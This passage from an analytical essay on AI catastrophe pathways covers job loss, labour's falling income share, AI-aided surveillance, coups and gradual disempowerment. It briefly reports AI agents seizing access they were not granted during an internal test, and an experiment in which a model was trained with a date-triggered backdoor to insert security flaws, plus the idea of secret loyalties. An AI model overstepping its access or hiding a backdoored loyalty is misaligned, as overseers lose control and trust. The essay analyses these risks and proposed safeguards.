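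The July attack counts against one part of this case. The agents took their access without first proving reliable, during a test inside the company that built them. No customer had yet adopted the model, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. But the attack also supports the case for ordinary controls, because the agents were running without several controls that OpenAI already had, and the company responded largely by adding more.

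Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption is already fast because people start using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that very advanced AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly about how soon such AI could arrive.

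If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, people will have time to learn which controls work while failures are still small. Slow adoption would protect less against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to AI one at a time and no AI agent has to break into a system.

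## Job loss and authoritarian misuse: slow pathways through institutions

AI could eliminate millions of jobs without causing a catastrophe, though losing work can ruin a household. US unemployment jumped to 14.8% in April 2020, well above the peak of the 2008–2009 recession. Government payments replaced so much of the lost income that poverty fell that year from nearly 12% to about 9% by the Census Bureau's broader measure. By the end of 2021, unemployment was below 4% again.

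Job losses far short of mass unemployment could pass the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold, so a more useful test is whether the harm lasts and whether people can still remedy it. Mass unemployment would be catastrophic if it lasted for decades and nobody replaced the lost income. It could become existential if people permanently lost the power to demand a share of what the economy produces.

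Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control ends with people who have no paid work and can't afford to live. Explaining why governments would let this happen takes further steps, about bargaining power and politics:

| Step | Evidence so far | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces demand for some workers | Young people's employment has fallen in exposed jobs, relative to other groups | Observed, but experts disagree about AI's part in it |
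| Unemployment becomes high and lasting | US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 | Assumed |
| Income moves from workers to owners | Labour's share of US income is at a record low | Observed, but most of the fall came before generative AI |
| Workers lose bargaining power | US pay is rising more slowly than prices | Experts disagree about the cause |
| Politics becomes unstable | Far-right parties gained after past financial crises | Observed for other shocks, assumed for AI |
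| The damage becomes very large or permanent | No precedent | Assumed |

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the best-known evidence of harm in payroll records. After ChatGPT's release, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). The same paper cites a study that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations as a whole. Both results can be right, since people under 26 are a small part of most occupations.

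Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same decline in public data. In employers' records, the number of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025, and rose by about 9% in other industries. The gap between the two kinds of industry was much smaller for workers aged 35 to 44. After allowing for that smaller gap, the number of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to other industries.

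A household survey showed a relative decline of about 12%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. When Meng and Chen gave large and small groups of workers equal weight, the decline shrank to about 2%, which could be due to chance.

The cause is harder to establish than the decline. The same calculation gives 15% for the downturn that began in 2001 and 18% for the one in 2008, long before generative AI. Employers often protect experienced staff in bad times by hiring fewer beginners. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, and this time they didn't. AI that does beginners' tasks would produce that pattern, but so would employers who hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped recruiting. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI.

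Studies of individual firms give better evidence of cause because they record who uses AI, but their results conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, one that found no such effect in Denmark, and one that links GitHub's coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of junior software engineers.

### Unemployment, productivity and labour's share

National figures show no mass unemployment. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0% from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). The rate can mislead because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped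 to 4%*, 2026). But even if all those people had wanted jobs, unemployment would have been only about 4.6%. An ageing workforce and lower immigration are a more ordinary explanation for the smaller labour force, and also mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed.

Pay gives more reason for concern. Hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year and prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income.

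A different official measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work. It has also reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but roughly seven to ten points of the eleven-point fall since early 2000 came before ChatGPT existed. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

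Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve also dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

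The evidence on productivity is also inconclusive. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. But the economist Gregory Daco says the US economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If he is right, something other than AI has been raising output per worker while workers' share of it fell.

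A falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. If total income grows from 100 to 120 and labour's share falls from 53% to 50%, workers' income still rises from 53 to 60. The order of the pathway is also doubtful, because workers can apparently lose bargaining power without losing their jobs first. Phillips reports that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last half-decade, a period when unemployment was mostly low.

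### Adjustment or a break with the past

Economists who expect the labor market to adjust point to new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Daron Acemoglu instead expects modest effects because he thinks AI will profitably take over only a small part of the work people do. In 2024 he estimated that it would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He based this estimate on the chatbots of the time. The agents of 2026 can do much more, so it is probably too low even if adoption stays slow.

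In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, wages can rise as long as some tasks still need people, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages collapse in the model if AI can eventually do every task.

Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine of them. Each worker can now produce ten times as much. If demand also grows tenfold, everyone keeps their job, but if it only doubles, four out of five workers lose theirs. Once AI can also do the tenth task, employers need no workers, however much demand grows. Low unemployment today is therefore weak evidence against large job losses later, because the worst losses could come when AI takes over the last few tasks.

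The two views do imply different things for the next few years:

| | If the economy adjusts | If AI breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | The decline levels off as employers create new junior roles | The decline spreads to older workers and other occupations |
| Unemployment | It rises in recessions and falls back afterwards | It rises while the economy grows, and stays high |
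| Pay | It follows productivity after a delay | It falls while productivity rises |
| Labour's share of income | It drifts slowly | It drops by several points within a few years |

In May 2025, Amodei warned more specifically that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment, at 4.0%, is far below that range, but his five-year window runs until 2030.

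The step from unemployment to political instability has some historical support. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% on average after financial crises. They found nothing similar after ordinary recessions, so lost income alone may not be enough to produce this shift. An extremist party gaining votes is also much less severe than a state collapsing.

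In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors and lorries had made redundant within a few decades. Unlike horses, people can vote, strike and own shares, and whether the economic pathway ends in catastrophe depends largely on whether they keep those powers.

### Three routes to authoritarian rule

| Question | Surveillance by an existing regime | Seizure of power | Slow erosion of checks |
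|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the harm? | A government that already represses people | A head of state, military officers or a company's leaders | An elected government |
| What does AI add? | Cheap monitoring of whole populations | Soldiers and staff that don't refuse orders | Officials that don't refuse, resign or leak |
| What steps lie between? | Collecting data, picking out opponents and punishing them | Control of advanced AI, then of the armed forces | Loyal people and systems replace independent ones |
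| What could stop it? | Splits within the regime, or protest | Shared control of AI, and human soldiers | Courts, elections and a free press |
| How does the harm reach catastrophic size? | The regime becomes permanent or spreads | A small group rules a major power and nobody can remove it | Elections can no longer change the government |
| Support | Observed, with some evidence of an effect on protest | Mostly assumed | Observed without AI, assumed with it |

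#### Surveillance and censorship

Mass surveillance used to require large numbers of people, but software can now do much of the monitoring. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants.

The most serious documented case is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the police combine data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to flag people as suspicious. Leaked documents published by journalists in 2019 show that the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to internment camps and placing 706 in criminal detention. It is unclear how much of the system was AI and how much was an ordinary database with simple rules. The decision to detain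 people on such a scale was political, and earlier dictatorships carried out mass detentions using paper files.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether such tools work. It compares Chinese localities over time and finds that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. People protest more in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less where the police had already bought more of the technology. This shows an effect on protest, but not that a regime will last longer.

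States also use AI for propaganda. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website that began using a language model to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. It is unknown whether the articles changed an election.

Watching the public protects a ruler from only some threats. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A dictator who wants to stay in power indefinitely therefore has more to fear from generals and colleagues than from crowds. AI could be used to watch these insiders too, but replacing them with AI would be a much bigger change.

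#### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let someone stage a coup without the many people it has always needed. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the attempt collapsed within three days. Members of an elite KGB unit had balked at storming the Russian parliament, which an army of machines that obeyed one person would have done.

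Davidson describes three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen, summarised in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025). Someone could subvert an existing military, a private group could build its own armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Developers or intruders could also train secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone.

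Experiments have shown that part of this is possible. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. But responding to a date is far simpler than serving one person's ambitions undetected for years.

The later steps have less support. No country has an army that could hold a capital without human soldiers, and a private group building one would need factories, which are hard to hide. It seems more likely that a military would buy autonomous weapons for ordinary reasons and so create the means for a coup before anyone planned one.

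#### Slow erosion of democratic checks

Elected leaders have weakened courts, election authorities and the press in several countries this century, including Venezuela and Turkey, without needing AI. AI could make this easier by replacing officials who might object with systems that follow instructions. A tax inspector ordered to audit the president's opponents, for example, can refuse or tell a journalist about the order.

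There is little evidence of this so far, although democracies use AI for politically sensitive tasks. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students whose social media appeared to support Hamas, and to cancel their visas. Officials made the policy, and AI gave them the ability to check many more accounts.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that rapid AI progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Their argument leaves out why voters and courts would fail to stop a leader who used AI for these purposes.

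### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, joins the economic and political risks into one pathway that doesn't require an AI system to plan a takeover or anyone to stage a coup. They argue that institutions serve people partly out of need. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that destroyed its own members would die out. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each of these institutions can neglect people and still thrive.

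Damage in one area makes the others worse. People without wages have less money to influence politics, their government has less reason to listen to them if its taxes come from AI companies, and AI-written media may persuade them to accept this. Each company or country that holds back from using AI loses to competitors that don't.

Oil states offer a rough comparison. Governments funded mainly by oil need less from their citizens, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A state's need for its citizens' labour may therefore matter less once the country has strong institutions, at least while its citizens can still work and fight.

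Davidson's economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would lose their wages but still own the companies, land and computers, so the income would go to them. They could also tax whatever AI systems earned. Because few people own much capital, he expects great inequality, but he doesn't see how everyone would lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. He guesses that outcome is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

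Kulveit replies that someone can own something on paper without controlling it. For example, the British government collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it spends them. Critics of this example point out that Parliament's forces fought Charles I and executed him, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of control.

Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, and people would rely on the state much more if they couldn't work. Today, someone who loses their savings can work to rebuild them. Pay and benefits make up about half of US income, so if paid work disappeared and total income stayed the same, the government would have to distribute about half of that income to replace them. If AI doubled total income, the government would have to distribute about a quarter. The country could afford that, but people would depend on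 a continuing political decision for income they now earn.

Davidson also objects that people can respond as the problem unfolds, when they will have much better information and AI to help them. One such response would be to give each person an AI representative that looks after their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit agrees that this would help but thinks it wouldn't be enough, because companies and governments would have representatives too and could afford better ones. Today a clever individual can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap AI model would have less chance against an expensive one, and the company's models could coordinate more easily. He thinks people would also need a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

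Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole scenario as sociologically thin. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows them down. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into irrelevance without strikes, new political parties or serious conflict, and thinks people's fear of advanced AI may cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Public support for slower development suggests that some of this resistance has started.

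This is a serious gap in the pathway, because public resistance is its main barrier. Resistance could still fail, though. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people who wait until AI can replace them will have lost one of their best ways to resist. Davidson's argument for responding later is weakest here. He still finds one version of the scenario worth considering, in which AI systems don't seek power but are slightly untrustworthy, and people who profit from them adopt beliefs that excuse this untrustworthiness.

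### Why company policies leave these risks out

The early steps of the job loss pathway are better documented than those of an engineered pandemic, because statistical agencies count jobs and wages every month, while nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic. The later steps are much vaguer. Unemployment becomes a catastrophe only if governments, courts and voters all fail for years, and few writers explain why they would, whereas a contagious disease can kill millions without any further decisions. An AI-enabled coup is specified about as well as a biological attack by a skilled group. Both have a clear actor and a clear contribution from AI, but their intermediate steps are untested. Gradual disempowerment is the least specified, because it lacks a full account of how people would fight back.

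These harms are also hard to date and attribute, which largely explains why the developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for job loss. No single release causes a fall in labour's share of income, and a company that withheld its model would change little if its competitors sold theirs.

That explanation is much weaker for coups, because a developer can guard against one without knowing when it might come. It can have outsiders test its models for secret loyalties, keep records of what its executives ask the models to do, and make sure no one person can give a powerful system hidden instructions.
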